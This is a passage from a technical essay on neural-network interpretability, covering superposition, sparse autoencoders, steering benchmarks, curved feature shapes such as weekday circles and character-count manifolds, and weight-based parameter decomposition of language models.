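Three features can share a plane in a similar way, with directions 120 degrees apart. If only one feature is active, its overlaps with the other two are negative and the ReLU removes them, so the reading is exact. But if all three are equally active, their directions cancel and *h* is zero, as it is when none is active, so no decoder can tell the two cases apart.

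### The toy models

In 2022 Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce such arrangements on its own. Their toy network compresses *d* features into *h* = *Wf*, where the columns of *W* are the feature directions, and is trained to reconstruct them as ReLU(*Wᵀh* + *b*). A negative *b* cancels small amounts of positive interference but also shrinks genuine signals. The researchers varied how sparse the features were and how much each counted towards the loss. In the trained networks, some features had their own dimension, others shared dimensions, and the rest were not represented.

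The shared directions often formed regular shapes, including opposite pairs, triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons. One measure of a feature's share of the space, when all directions have length one, is 1 divided by the sum of the squared dot products of its direction with every direction, including itself. By this measure, a feature gets half a dimension in an opposite pair and two fifths of a dimension in a pentagon.

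The toy models show what a network can learn when experimenters make the features sparse and additive. The shapes the features form are less dependable. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a model with a quadratic objective tends towards one large shared block, whereas the ReLU model forms small shapes. Correlated features can also settle into clusters or circles, which complicates the case for circular features.

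Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, analysed a contrasting case, a network with dense inputs and purely linear readouts. With *N* units, the best such network keeps only the *N* most useful features and does not pack in any others. A feature's usefulness is how often its task appears multiplied by how much the feature contributes to that task. They also found that larger language models represented more features of rare, complex tasks, but this would be true whether the extra features had their own dimensions or shared them.

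### Capacity by decoder

How many features a layer can hold depends on the method used to read them. Suppose at most *k* of the *d* features are active at once, with strengths between −1 and 1.

One option is a single fixed linear map that reads every feature to within a set error. If the largest overlap between directions is *μ*, then *k* active features can contribute interference of up to *kμ*. When features far outnumber dimensions, *μ* can't be much smaller than 1/√*m*, so keeping *kμ* small takes a width *m* of order *k*². This argument doesn't rule out a better linear map, but according to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Garg and colleagues (2026) proved that the required width is nearly quadratic in *k* even for the best choice of directions and readout. Their lower bound covers worst-case inputs and values of *k* up to about log *d*, and average accuracy on real inputs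 may be better.

The other option is sparse optimisation, which finds the feature strengths that reproduce each vector *h* with the smallest total absolute value. Candès and colleagues (2006) showed that a width of order *k* log(*d*/*k*) is enough for exact recovery, provided the directions meet a condition that suitable random ones satisfy. Doubling the number of active features roughly quadruples the width that the linear map needs, but only about doubles the width that sparse optimisation needs. In both cases the required width grows only logarithmically with *d*, so a layer can in principle represent exponentially many features, as long as few are active at once.

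A real network has neither decoder. Its next layer usually takes weighted sums and applies a fixed function to each, and nobody has established how much width that kind of readout needs. If a layer stores features that only an iterative search could extract, later layers might be unable to use them. Researchers have given this as a reason for building sparse autoencoders with a simple one-step encoder, though according to the survey this concern remains untested.

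Storing features is also easier than computing with them. Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU separately to each of 100 sparse features. Its loss was lower than it would have been if it had computed 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest, so it seemed to be computing more functions than it had neurons. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) traced the gain to accidental linear mixing in the training target, and when they removed the mixing, the gain disappeared. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then trained on the task without the mixing. With squared error, the network computed half the features and ignored the others. With a fourth-power loss, it spread each feature over 5 to 7 neurons and used each neuron for 10 to 12 features. Networks can therefore learn to compute in superposition, but language models aren't trained with either of these losses,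 so it isn't clear that they do.

### What a sparse autoencoder optimises

In a real network nobody knows the directions *wᵢ* in advance, and a sparse autoencoder estimates them from activation vectors alone. It first computes the activity of each latent,

*zᵢ* = ReLU(*eᵢ·h* + *bᵢ*)

where *eᵢ* is a fitted set of weights and *bᵢ* a fitted constant. It then rebuilds the vector from the latents' own directions *Dᵢ* and a constant vector *c*:

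*ĥ* = *c* + Σ *zᵢDᵢ*

Training adjusts all of these to minimise the average of

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + *λ* Σ *zᵢ*‖*Dᵢ*‖

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. On its own it would allow any number of latents to be active, and with enough of them the autoencoder could copy the vector without finding any structure in it. The second term penalizes activity, and the constant *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty includes the length of *Dᵢ* because otherwise the autoencoder could make *zᵢ* tiny and *Dᵢ* very long, which would keep the reconstruction the same while reducing the penalty to almost nothing.

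The sparsity penalty also shrinks activations. Suppose one latent, with a direction of length one and activation *z*, has to account for a component of size *a*. The loss is (*a* − *z*)² + *λz*, which is smallest at *z* = *a* − *λ*/2. The activation is therefore too small by *λ*/2, and it is zero for any component smaller than *λ*/2. Later designs avoid this shrinkage, for example by removing the penalty and keeping a fixed number of the most active latents.

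The researcher chooses the number of latents in a dictionary, so that number is not an estimate of *d*. A second training run may also produce partly different latents.

### The Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries

Early sparse autoencoders worked on very small models, and it was unclear whether the method would work on a large one. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's production models. They recorded the residual stream halfway through the model and fitted three dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token (a word or part of a word), and together they explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

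Over a sample of ten million tokens, about 2% of the latents in the smallest dictionary never activated, compared with 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. The largest dictionary had roughly 12 million active latents, only a little over four times as many as the middle one, although it was eight times the size.

The evidence that latents match features came partly from checking what activates them. One latent responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, another to neuroscience and another to transit infrastructure such as tunnels. A second model, Claude 3 Opus, graded from 0 to 3 how well the text that activated a latent fitted its description. Some latents responded to the same concept in several languages and in pictures, though the autoencoder was trained only on text. This is hard to explain if the latents only detect particular words.

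Templeton and colleagues chose their four detailed examples because they were straightforward, and did not present them as typical. The graded passages, like a neuron's top-activating examples, don't show that the latent fires whenever the Golden Gate Bridge is present.

Templeton and colleagues ran steering tests to check whether the latents affect the model's output. When they held a latent at a chosen value while the model wrote, the output shifted in line with the latent's description. This happened with latents connected with deception, sycophancy and power-seeking as well as with harmless ones. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, they tuned the strengths by hand and reported selected successes, so the tests are good evidence that some latents have the expected effect but don't show how many do. Templeton and colleagues also warn against reading much into the existence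 of a latent for lying, since a model can represent lying without telling any lies.

Interpretability scores are weaker evidence than they look, because a sparse autoencoder can evidently score well with directions that have hardly learned anything. Korznikov and colleagues (2026) fitted sparse autoencoders in which some parts stayed at, or close to, their random starting values while the rest trained as usual. These scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, and did about as well on a test of editing facts. Training did make a difference in a test by Makelov and colleagues, who examined whether changing a few latents could control which of two names GPT-2 Small used to complete a sentence. Autoencoders with random directions did markedly worse on this test than trained ones.

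### Polysemantic neurons without crowding

Polysemantic neurons were among the main reasons for suspecting superposition, but they can occur without it, as a rotated code shows. Lecomte and colleagues (2024) found another way this can happen, described in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, in networks with at least as many neurons as features, where each feature could have had its own neuron. The random weights at the start of training can happen to favour the same neuron for two features, and noise or a pressure for sparse activity can then keep both features there.

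Such collisions should be common. If each of 1,000 features leaned towards one of 10,000 neurons at random, we would expect about 50 pairs of features to share a neuron, even with ten neurons per feature. Lecomte and colleagues demonstrated the mechanism in simplified settings and observed it in trained models, but no one has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a language model comes from accidental collisions and how much from a shortage of dimensions.

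The mechanism isn't evidence against superposition, but it means that widening a network need not make its neurons cleaner.

### The AxBench result

If dictionaries find the directions that a model uses, steering with those directions should work well. AxBench, a benchmark by Wu and colleagues (2025), compared dictionaries with simpler methods on 500 concepts in two Gemma models. It used each method to try to bring a concept into the model's answers. A language model then judged whether the concept appeared, whether the answer followed the instruction and whether it was fluent. The benchmark combined the three ratings into a score from 0 to 2 using a harmonic mean, so that high ratings on two could not offset a very low rating on the third.

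| Method | Mean steering score |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 |
| Rank-one finetuning of the representation | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder latents | 0.165 |

Difference in means is a simple method that subtracts the average activation vector for texts without the concept from the average for texts with it. It beat the latents overall, though it won only 58.7% of the comparisons on individual concepts. Supervised methods also did better at detecting the concepts.

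AxBench casts doubt on whether a sparse autoencoder is a good way to find concepts' directions, but not on the linear representation hypothesis. Difference in means also produces a direction, so its success is mild evidence that the concepts have directions.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) reply that the benchmark picked the wrong latents because it relied on automatic labels to match latents to concepts. When they labelled and selected latents with supervision instead, steering came close to the benchmark's reference for LoRA, a form of finetuning that takes less compute than full finetuning, although prompting still did better. So the dictionary seems to have contained more useful directions than its labels suggested. But the appeal of a dictionary is that it needs no labelled examples, and a researcher who has them can compute a difference in means without a dictionary.

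The better argument for dictionaries is that they can find concepts nobody thought to look for, which a benchmark with a fixed list can't measure. Marks and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing this. They trained a classifier to distinguish two professions on data where gender perfectly predicted profession. A person then read the 67 latents that most affected the classifier in Pythia-70M, a small language model, and switched off the 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession. Accuracy on the combination of gender and profession where the classifier did worst rose from 24.4% to 76.0%, while switching off 55 random latents left accuracy unchanged.

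This is good evidence that the latents separated gender from profession well enough to be useful. It is less clear that they did so better than other methods would. A classifier built from 20 hand-picked keywords scored 67.7% on the same model, and on the larger Gemma-2-2B it scored 86.7%, compared with 50.0% for the edited classifier. The person reading the latents also knew what the task was, and so supplied some of the supervision.

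### The missing count

Counting a layer's features could test the claim that it holds more features than dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey led from the University of Cambridge, found no trained network for which anyone had reported such a count at a stated tolerance. Two studies came close. Gurnee and colleagues (2023) found that the sum of three neurons could distinguish one compound word almost perfectly from other word combinations, but said they had not shown that features outnumbered neurons. Liu and colleagues (2025) treated every token in the vocabulary as a feature and found that loss fell with width roughly as superposition predicts. They measured overlap at the output layer, which provides little evidence about the layers in between.

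To count features properly, researchers start with a layer of *m* dimensions, a body of text and a list of features. They then specify what kind of decoder they will allow and set a tolerance, for example that the decoder must explain at least 90% of each feature's variance. A single decoder must meet the tolerance for every feature on the list, and each feature's direction must overlap with at least one other. The survey defines the packing degree as the number of features that pass, divided by *m*. A value above 1 would establish superposition for those features. Showing that the value is at most 1 is harder, because researchers must prove that no permitted decoder could do better, and failing to find one doesn't prove this.

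Deciding what belongs on the list is the difficult part. Suppose a two-dimensional layer stores two numbers, *x* and *y*. Weighted sums recover *x*, *y*, *x* + *y* and *x* − *y* exactly, so a researcher who counted every recoverable quantity would find at least four features in two dimensions. The list needs a rule that excludes anything that can be worked out from the other entries. The rule should also exclude properties that are readable by accident. Hänni and colleagues (2024) showed that suitable random networks already make every "A and B" combination of their inputs readable. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) found that a probe could predict castling rights fairly well from an untrained chess network, because castling rights correlate with the move number. At a minimum, researchers would have to repeat the count on an untrained copy of the network.

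Labelling is another difficulty. A layer with 4,096 dimensions needs a list of at least 4,097 features, about eight times as many concepts as AxBench used. If a feature is present on one token in 100,000, collecting a thousand examples means labelling about 100 million tokens. Language models could do the labelling, but a labeller that wrongly marked one token in 100,000 would produce as many false examples as true ones, and even a perfect decoder would then seem to fail. The rarest features, which superposition should pack most easily, are therefore the hardest to count.

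The choice of layer matters for the dispute with Cammarata because the residual stream has fewer dimensions than an MLP layer has neurons. Features could outnumber the stream's dimensions while each still had its own MLP neuron. The number of features would count against the neuron view only if it exceeded the number of MLP neurons.

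## The view that low-dimensional shapes are the units

Counting features by their directions assumes that each feature has one. A compass heading doesn't fit this assumption well, because it returns to its starting value after a full turn, while a point moving steadily along a straight line never returns to its start. Researchers who treat shapes as the units think such a variable occupies a manifold, a low-dimensional and possibly curved shape in activation space, and that a single direction captures only part of it.

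### Rings and tori in the brain

The standard examples come from neuroscience. Each head-direction cell fires fastest when the animal faces a particular way. The four idealised neurons that illustrated the population vector behave similarly. For a heading *θ*, their activation vector is (cos *θ*, sin *θ*, −cos *θ*, −sin *θ*), which traces a circle as the animal turns. The heading alone locates a point on the circle, so its intrinsic dimension is one, but it spans a plane, so its linear dimension is two. A single weighted sum of the activations cannot distinguish every heading, since cos *θ*, for example, is the same at 30 degrees and at 330.

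A grid cell fires when an animal is at any of many places in a room, and these places form a triangular lattice. Cells in the same group have lattices with the same spacing and orientation, but shifted relative to one another. If the animal walks one spacing along either of two lattice axes, the whole group returns to the activity it started with. The group therefore encodes position as two angles, and the set of all pairs of angles is a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Each cell fires when the animal's position corresponds to a point in one patch of the torus.

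Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks*, the first essay in a 2026 series, argues for shapes in artificial networks and cites Chung and Abbott (2021) among its forerunners in neuroscience. Goodfire also published Cammarata's case for neurons five months later. The essay compares shapes to the data structures of a computer program. Someone who didn't know what bits were could only partly work out how a laptop sorts a list.

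Its main example is a small model trained to predict the next image of a car in a valley. The model's vectors for different car positions formed a curved string. When the researchers moved the vector along the string, the predicted car moved smoothly over the hill. When they moved it in a straight line between two points on the string, the image became garbled or, where the line crossed another part of the string, the car jumped to the position represented there. The demonstration is clear, but the model's world contains little besides the car's position and speed.

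### Counting characters in a line

The most detailed evidence comes from *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), which works out how a large language model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, decides where to break lines in text of fixed width. The input doesn't state the width or how many characters the line already has. In one prompt, the limit is 50 characters, the current line has 42, and the likely next word, "aluminum", needs ten with its space and full stop. Only eight are left, so the model should start a new line. To do this, it has to count the characters since the last break, infer the limit from earlier lines, subtract to find the space left, and compare that with the length of the likely next word.

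Gurnee and colleagues found that a linear probe on the residual stream after layer 1 predicts the character count with an R² of 0.985. They also averaged the layer 2 vectors for each count from 1 to 150, and the averages formed a twisting curve that needed six straight axes to capture 95% of its variance. The probe's accuracy doesn't show that the count has a single direction, because a curve can advance steadily along one direction while bending in others, as a spiral staircase does.

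The curve is a compromise between placing the 150 counts on a straight line and giving each its own perpendicular axis. On a line, spacing the counts far enough apart to distinguish them despite noise would make the vector for 150 much longer than the vector for 1. Separate axes would avoid this but require 150 dimensions. A curve that winds through six dimensions keeps neighbouring counts distinguishable and all the vectors at similar lengths. It also produces a recognisable pattern in which the similarity between two vectors falls as their counts get further apart, turns negative, and then rises again.

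Several attention heads, the components of a transformer that move information between word positions, build this curve together. The output of each important head in the first layer lies almost on a straight line, but their sum is curved. Each head starts with a rough estimate of the number of tokens times an average length of about four characters, then corrects for tokens longer or shorter than average. Five first-layer heads predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads across two layers reach 0.97.

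### Rotating the count to find the limit

An attention head computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at each earlier one, and attends most where their dot product is largest. The vectors at line breaks represent line width along a curve like the one for the count. Gurnee and colleagues found heads that twist the count curve so that a count of *i* aligns with a width slightly larger than *i*.

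A circle shows why this helps. Put the count *i* at an angle *ai* and the width *k* at an angle *ak*, with *a* small enough that the numbers don't wrap around. If the head first turns the count by *aε*, the dot product is

cos(*a*(*k* − *i* − *ε*))

The head's attention score is largest when exactly *ε* characters remain, whatever the width of the line. If the count and the width were each a single number along one direction, the head could only multiply them, and the product *ik* would grow steadily as the line fills, with no peak near the end. So the head needs the extra dimension to detect when the count is close to the width.

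The output of a single head can't distinguish every possible number of characters left in the line. One head that Gurnee and colleagues examined, for example, gives similar outputs with 5 characters left and with 17. The model uses several heads with different offsets, and their summed output traces a two-dimensional curve that spaces out the possible counts evenly. Near the end of the model, the number of characters left and the length of the next word lie on nearly perpendicular axes, so a flat boundary can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. On real text, this boundary identified line breaks with an AUC of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

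The interventions support this account. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the count subspace at one early layer, the loss rose substantially only where the next token was a line break. When they replaced the average vector for 42 characters with the average for another count, changing only the six dimensions of the curve, the model's line-break prediction changed.

They also used the mechanism to predict a failure. Some of the counting heads attend to the characters "@@", which mark where a line count might restart in listings of code changes. Inserting "@@" into the aluminum prompt diverted the attention of these heads and disrupted the prediction of a line break, which previously had a probability of 0.79. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried left the line break as the top prediction. The exceptions were mostly related to code, and many of them also diverted the heads' attention.

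This is the best evidence that a language model computes with a shape, but it doesn't show that a dictionary description is wrong. Gurnee and colleagues also found ten latents for the count, each active over its own range, such as 35–55 or 45–65 characters. Two or three neighbouring latents at a time could closely rebuild the curve. They treat the latents and the curve as two descriptions of the same object, with a "complexity tax" for using the longer one. They also needed the latents to find the curve, because they had first looked for the wrong quantities with probes and patching. They relied on latents alone for the steps that choose the next word. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* repeated the setup on other models and found similar position latents, though the automatic labels often failed to describe the latents' role in counting.

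### Weekdays and months

Character counts are numbers, so a curve is perhaps unsurprising. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for shapes among ordinary concepts. To exclude pairs of one-dimensional features that happen to lie in the same plane, they defined a feature as reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into two parts that are either statistically independent, like latitude and longitude, or never active together, like breeds of dog. A circle can't be split in either way. Its coordinates satisfy *x*² + *y*² = *r*², so knowing *x* leaves only two possible values of *y*, and rotating the axes doesn't change this.

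Engels et al. grouped the latents of a sparse autoencoder by the similarity of their directions and examined the activations reconstructed from each group. In GPT-2 small, they found circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century. These ranked 9th, 28th and 15th respectively out of 1,000 groups on a combined measure of irreducibility. Most of the other high-ranking groups had no obvious interpretation, and they were unsure whether their method had missed shapes or few existed.

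They then gave models questions such as what day comes two days from Monday.

| Model | Weekdays correct | Months correct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |
| Guessing at random | 7 of 49 | 12 of 144 |

A network can contain a circle without being able to do the arithmetic that the circle seems suited to. GPT-2 small, for example, has clean circles but does no better than guessing at that arithmetic.

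In the two models that could do the task, Engels and colleagues moved the starting day's vector to another day's point on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the layer's whole vector. They also tried points inside and outside the circle, and in Mistral the answer depended mainly on the point's angle. The plane they found with the autoencoder worked nearly as well as one fitted directly to the task, and it transferred better to neighbouring layers.

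This shows that the models use the circle to get the starting day, but not that they add days by moving around it. Seven points in a plane are easy to tell apart in any order, so later layers might use the circle only to identify the day.

### Adding months in base ten

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that when Llama 3.1 8B is asked, for example, what month comes six months after August, it instead adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 into February.

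The circle is present at the word for the starting month. The model combines the month with the offset at the last word of the question, around layer 18, but a circle for the answer doesn't appear there reliably until layers 22 to 25. Feucht and colleagues also patched activity between tasks. When they copied the sum from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they patched from a question about months into an addition prompt, the model produced the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases. Some of the model's mistakes came after the addition. It gave the wrong month for "twenty months after October", but patching showed that it had often computed the sum, 30, correctly.

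The result counts against the month circle as the place where the addition happens, but not against shapes in general. Feucht and colleagues found that the model represents the sum on circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit ordinary decimal numbers. They trained probes for these circles only on addition, yet moving the activity around the circles changed the model's answers about months, weekdays and hours. But they had to make the change ten times as strong as the natural activity, which suggests that the computation doesn't happen entirely on the circles.

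The addition is also a good example for the neuron view, because only 28 MLP neurons, about 0.2% of those in layer 18, perform it across all the tasks. These neurons form clusters, each of which handles one period. A complete account of this calculation seems to need both the neurons and the circles they write to.

### Steering along a curve

If a variable lies on a curve, steering should work better along the curve than straight across it. On a ring of seven equally spaced days, the midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Friday is only cos(180° × 3/7) ≈ 0.22 of the radius from the centre. The model may have rarely produced activations in that region during training.

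Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* compared the two paths in Llama 3.1 8B. Along the fitted curve, the most likely answer moved through the days in order from Monday to Friday. Along the straight line, the model gave some probability to words that weren't days. The researchers also searched for changes to the activity that would produce the natural sequence of answers, and the path they found closely followed the curve. Steering along the curve improves control, but this doesn't establish that the points between the days mean anything.

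*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested those points and found little sign that they do. The smooth change in answers occurs when researchers steer at layer 28, close to the output. When Gupta and colleagues steered the same model at layer 2, the output barely changed near each day, then switched quickly on the way to the next. Small changes to the vector also had the least effect at the seven days. They conclude that the ring behaves more like seven separate states.

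The space between two days on the ring might represent the time of day. Engels and colleagues found that "very late on Monday" lies slightly towards Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues reproduced the shift, but for clock times it was at most 6.3 degrees, while adjacent days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, and phrases like "very rainy" moved the vector about as much. Steering halfway towards the next day changed the model's predicted time by less than 0.02 hours. Steering by the same amount in a direction outside the ring changed it by one to two hours, so the model represents the time of day, but not in the space between weekdays.

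Uncertainty between two days didn't produce vectors in the gaps between days either. As prompts moved from "always on Monday" towards an even split between two days, the vectors stayed in one day's direction from the centre, but their distance from it fell by 21–27%. In natural text, the preceding words shifted all seven days by the same amount, which caused most of the apparent overlap between days. Removing that shift reduced the spread from 0.65 to 0.23 of the ring's radius and left seven clusters.

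Weekdays are a hard case for the view that representations are continuous shapes, since there are only seven of them. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge this and leave continuous variables such as colour for later work. They also caution that part of the step pattern comes from the output scores of the weekday words, and that nobody yet understands why some regions of activation space are insensitive to small changes. Their results show that a smooth curve through seven points is not evidence of a continuous variable. This result doesn't extend to the character count, where the curve passes through 150 observed values.

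### Dictionaries on curved features

A researcher who reads a sparse autoencoder's latents one at a time can miss a curved shape that the autoencoder reconstructs accurately. If the shape is a circle of radius one and the autoencoder may use only one latent per input, the squared error for a point is sin²*φ*, where *φ* is the angle between the point and the nearest latent's direction. With seven evenly spaced latents, the worst squared error is 0.19, and with seventy it is 0.002. A larger autoencoder can therefore divide the circle more finely, although the circle still represents a single variable. If the autoencoder may use two latents at once, four latents pointing right, up, left and down can reconstruct every point exactly.

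Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, describe three ways a sparse autoencoder can represent such a shape. In capture, a small fixed group of latents spans the whole shape, like the four in the example. In shattering, each latent covers its own small region. In dilution, many redundant latents with partly overlapping ranges are active together. On artificial data made by mixing known shapes, capture was best when the autoencoder used about four latents per input, and worse with more or fewer. In language models, they found mostly dilution.

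Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* gives temperature as an example. One latent covers cold weather and another covers extreme heat. Both labels are accurate, but neither indicates that temperature is a scale. The company's opening essay describes a curve of words that rhyme more or less well with "-ore". None of the 23 latents that reconstruct the curve has a label about rhyme. Their labels include words beginning with "Hor", human evolutionary history, and the names of parties in legal opinions.

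Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this explains why retraining a dictionary produces different latents and why steering with one latent often works badly. The explanation for retraining is plausible, because the same curve can be divided in many equally good ways. But Gurnee and colleagues found that dictionaries of different sizes divided the character count into very similar ranges. The explanation for steering is weaker. In AxBench, a simple difference in means also steered in a straight line but did better overall than the latents, so curvature can't be the whole reason the latents did poorly.

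Researchers can try to reassemble the shape afterwards by grouping latents. Bhalla and colleagues grouped them by whether they tend to fire together or to exclude each other, then examined the space each group spans. They argue that grouping latents by similar directions, as Engels and colleagues did, can miss shapes.

A block-sparse featurizer tries to prevent the problem by grouping latents into blocks and limiting how many blocks are active. For a point at angle *θ* on the circle, an ordinary sparsity penalty on the four latents is proportional to |cos *θ*| + |sin *θ*|. This is 1 when the point lies along a latent's direction and 1.41 halfway between two of them, so training favours adding latents at the angles where the penalty is higher. A block can have two or more coordinates, and the featurizer can penalise each block by the length of its vector, √(*z*₁² + *z*₂²) for two coordinates.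 This length is the same all the way round the circle, so dividing the circle among more latents no longer reduces the penalty. The researcher still has to choose the size of the blocks. A block with two coordinates can also represent two unrelated features that often occur together, so finding a block is not evidence that its contents form one feature.

### Circles from word statistics

A rival explanation for the weekday and month circles doesn't require a two-dimensional feature. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace the circles to how often words appear near one another. In ordinary text, how strongly two months are associated depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year, not on which months they are.

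The same reasoning for weekdays shows how a circle follows. Write the associations between the seven days in a table with seven rows and seven columns. If only the distance between days matters, each row is the previous row shifted by one place, and the patterns that best summarise such a table are sines and cosines. When the slowest wave is the strongest, the best two-dimensional summary gives day *j* the coordinates

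√(2*λ*/7) × (cos(2π*j*/7), sin(2π*j*/7))

where *λ* measures the strength of that wave in the table. These are seven equally spaced points on a circle. Faster waves add the ripples that researchers see in curves for years and other long sequences.

Karkada and colleagues tested the prediction for the months of the year with word embeddings, simple models that give each word a fixed vector and learn only from which words occur together. The embeddings of the months formed the predicted circle, and the months in a large language model had a similar shape. Nobody trained the embeddings to answer calendar questions, so, like GPT-2 small, they show that a circle can appear without any computation that uses it.

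Karkada and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Prieto and colleagues, who found cyclic correlations between months in Wikipedia. Nonlinear autoencoders trained on such data learned circles by roughly keeping the directions of greatest variance. On this account, the twelve months could be twelve ordinary features whose directions overlap according to how closely the months are associated. The circle would then describe how those directions are arranged, and a dictionary with one latent per month would not be splitting a single feature into pieces. The statistical definition of irreducibility can't rule this out, and Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their definition isn't based on interventions.

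In its opening essay, Goodfire accepts that the circles come from the statistics of text, so the two sides mostly agree about origins but disagree about whether the circle is a unit of the network's computation. The statistical account works well for months, which are words with neighbours in text. It fits less well for character counts in wrapped lines, because the tokens don't come labelled with a count and the network has to compute it before placing it on a curve.

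### Telling a working shape from an inherited one

Swapping one value for another can't show whether a network computes with a shape. Turning the weekday ring by a seventh of a turn puts Monday exactly where Tuesday was. This would change the network's answer whether it adds days by rotating the ring or looks up a separate response for each of the seven points.

Changing the operation would be more informative. In the line-length task, researchers could edit the boundary heads to rotate the count curve by five more characters without changing the curve itself. If the network relies on the rotation, it should start breaking lines about five characters early at every width, including widths the researchers didn't use to design the edit. Such a uniform change would be unlikely in a network with a separate rule for each pair of count and width. Gurnee and colleagues already have the weights that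 perform the rotation, but their published interventions changed the counts. For the month circle, the corresponding operation would be a rotation by the number of months to add, but the base-ten result suggests that Llama 3.1 8B doesn't perform one.

Training experiments could separately test where the circle comes from. One small model would learn from text in which the months have their usual associations but nobody does calendar arithmetic. Another would learn calendar arithmetic from text in which the associations no longer follow the order of the year. A circle in the first model would come from the text, while a circle that appeared only in the second would be evidence that learning the arithmetic had created it. For the second model, the experimenters would have to scramble the months' links with words like "snow" and "harvest" as well as with each other. When Karkada and colleagues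 deleted every sentence in which two months occurred together, the circle survived in embeddings of moderate size because the use of many other words also varies with the time of year.

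## The view that the weights hold the explanation

Word embeddings place the months on a circle even though they were not trained for calendar tasks, so finding such a circle in a model does not show that the model uses it. Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* raises this worry more generally. It distinguishes features of the activations, which help explain the statistics of a layer's activity, from features of the model, which the model's own computations use. Researchers who decompose one layer's activations in isolation are likely to find features of the activations.

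Suppose a layer receives pictures of coloured shapes, and the later layers use only the colour. The shape still affects the activation vectors, so a sparse autoencoder would probably assign latents to it, even though nothing the network does afterwards depends on shape. On this view, researchers should look for parts of the weights that act as mechanisms, because the weights determine what the network does with its activations.

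Superposition also makes it harder to trace connections between features. To measure how strongly feature A affects feature B, a researcher can multiply the weight matrix by A's direction and measure the result along B's. Suppose the network has a connection of strength 1 from A to B, and a third feature, C, has a direction that overlaps with A's by 0.2. The same measurement from C to B gives 0.2, even if the network has no mechanism linking them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a report by Olah and colleagues (2025), labelled low-confidence, in which genuine and accidental connections overlapped in size, so no threshold could separate them.

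A commenter defending *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* agrees that the post is "not a knockdown argument". Activations depend partly on earlier weights, and a connection matters only if the network produces activations that use it. Methods that decompose weights therefore need data too.

### Splitting a weight matrix

The main method is parameter decomposition, which writes the weights as a sum of components. In recent versions, each component is a rank-one matrix:

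*W* ≈ Σ *uᵢvᵢ*ᵀ

Given an input vector *x*, component *i* computes the dot product of *x* with one direction, *vᵢ*, and adds another direction, *uᵢ*, scaled by that product, to the output. The matrix can have more components than rows or columns, so the components can act on features in superposition.

The weights alone don't determine how to split a matrix into components. For example, the matrix that leaves every two-dimensional vector unchanged is the sum of two components, one that copies the first coordinate and one that copies the second. It is also the sum of two components that copy the parts of the vector along (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. If the layer only receives (1, 0) or (0, 1), the first split needs only one component for each input, while the second needs both.

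*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first method of this kind, attribution-based parameter decomposition. The method required the components to add up to the original weights, with as few as possible needed for any input and each as simple as possible. Each component covered all of the network's weights, so storing one took as much memory as the network itself. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) called the method impractical because of the computation it required and its sensitivity to settings. The new method used rank-one components and tested which ones an input needs by weakening components at random.

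In May 2026 came the first decomposition of a whole language model, by Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. Goodfire published this work too. The method works as follows:

1. An auxiliary network takes the model's activations and gives each component an importance *g* between 0 and 1 at each token.
2. The researchers multiply each component by a number between its *g* and 1. A component with *g* = 1 stays whole, while one with *g* = 0 can be present, absent or anything in between.
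3. They run the altered model and penalise any change in its output. They choose some of the multipliers at random and others by searching for the combination that does the most damage.
4. Further penalties keep the importances low and discourage components that are important on many tokens.
5. One extra component per matrix holds whatever the others leave out, so the total exactly equals the original weights. Training keeps this remainder small, and the model should work without it.

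The model has to tolerate every combination of removals because a weaker test is easy to pass. Suppose two components write equal and opposite vectors. Removing both changes nothing, but removing either one does, so both should count as important. A decomposition could also pass a weaker test by giving every training example its own component, chosen to produce the right output, without explaining how the model works. Partly restoring the other examples' components would disrupt the output, so the stricter test would detect this.

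### A four-layer language model

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them outside the word embeddings, and decomposed its 24 weight matrices. They allowed 38,912 components, but only about 10,000 were ever noticeably important, and the model needed an average of 205 per token.

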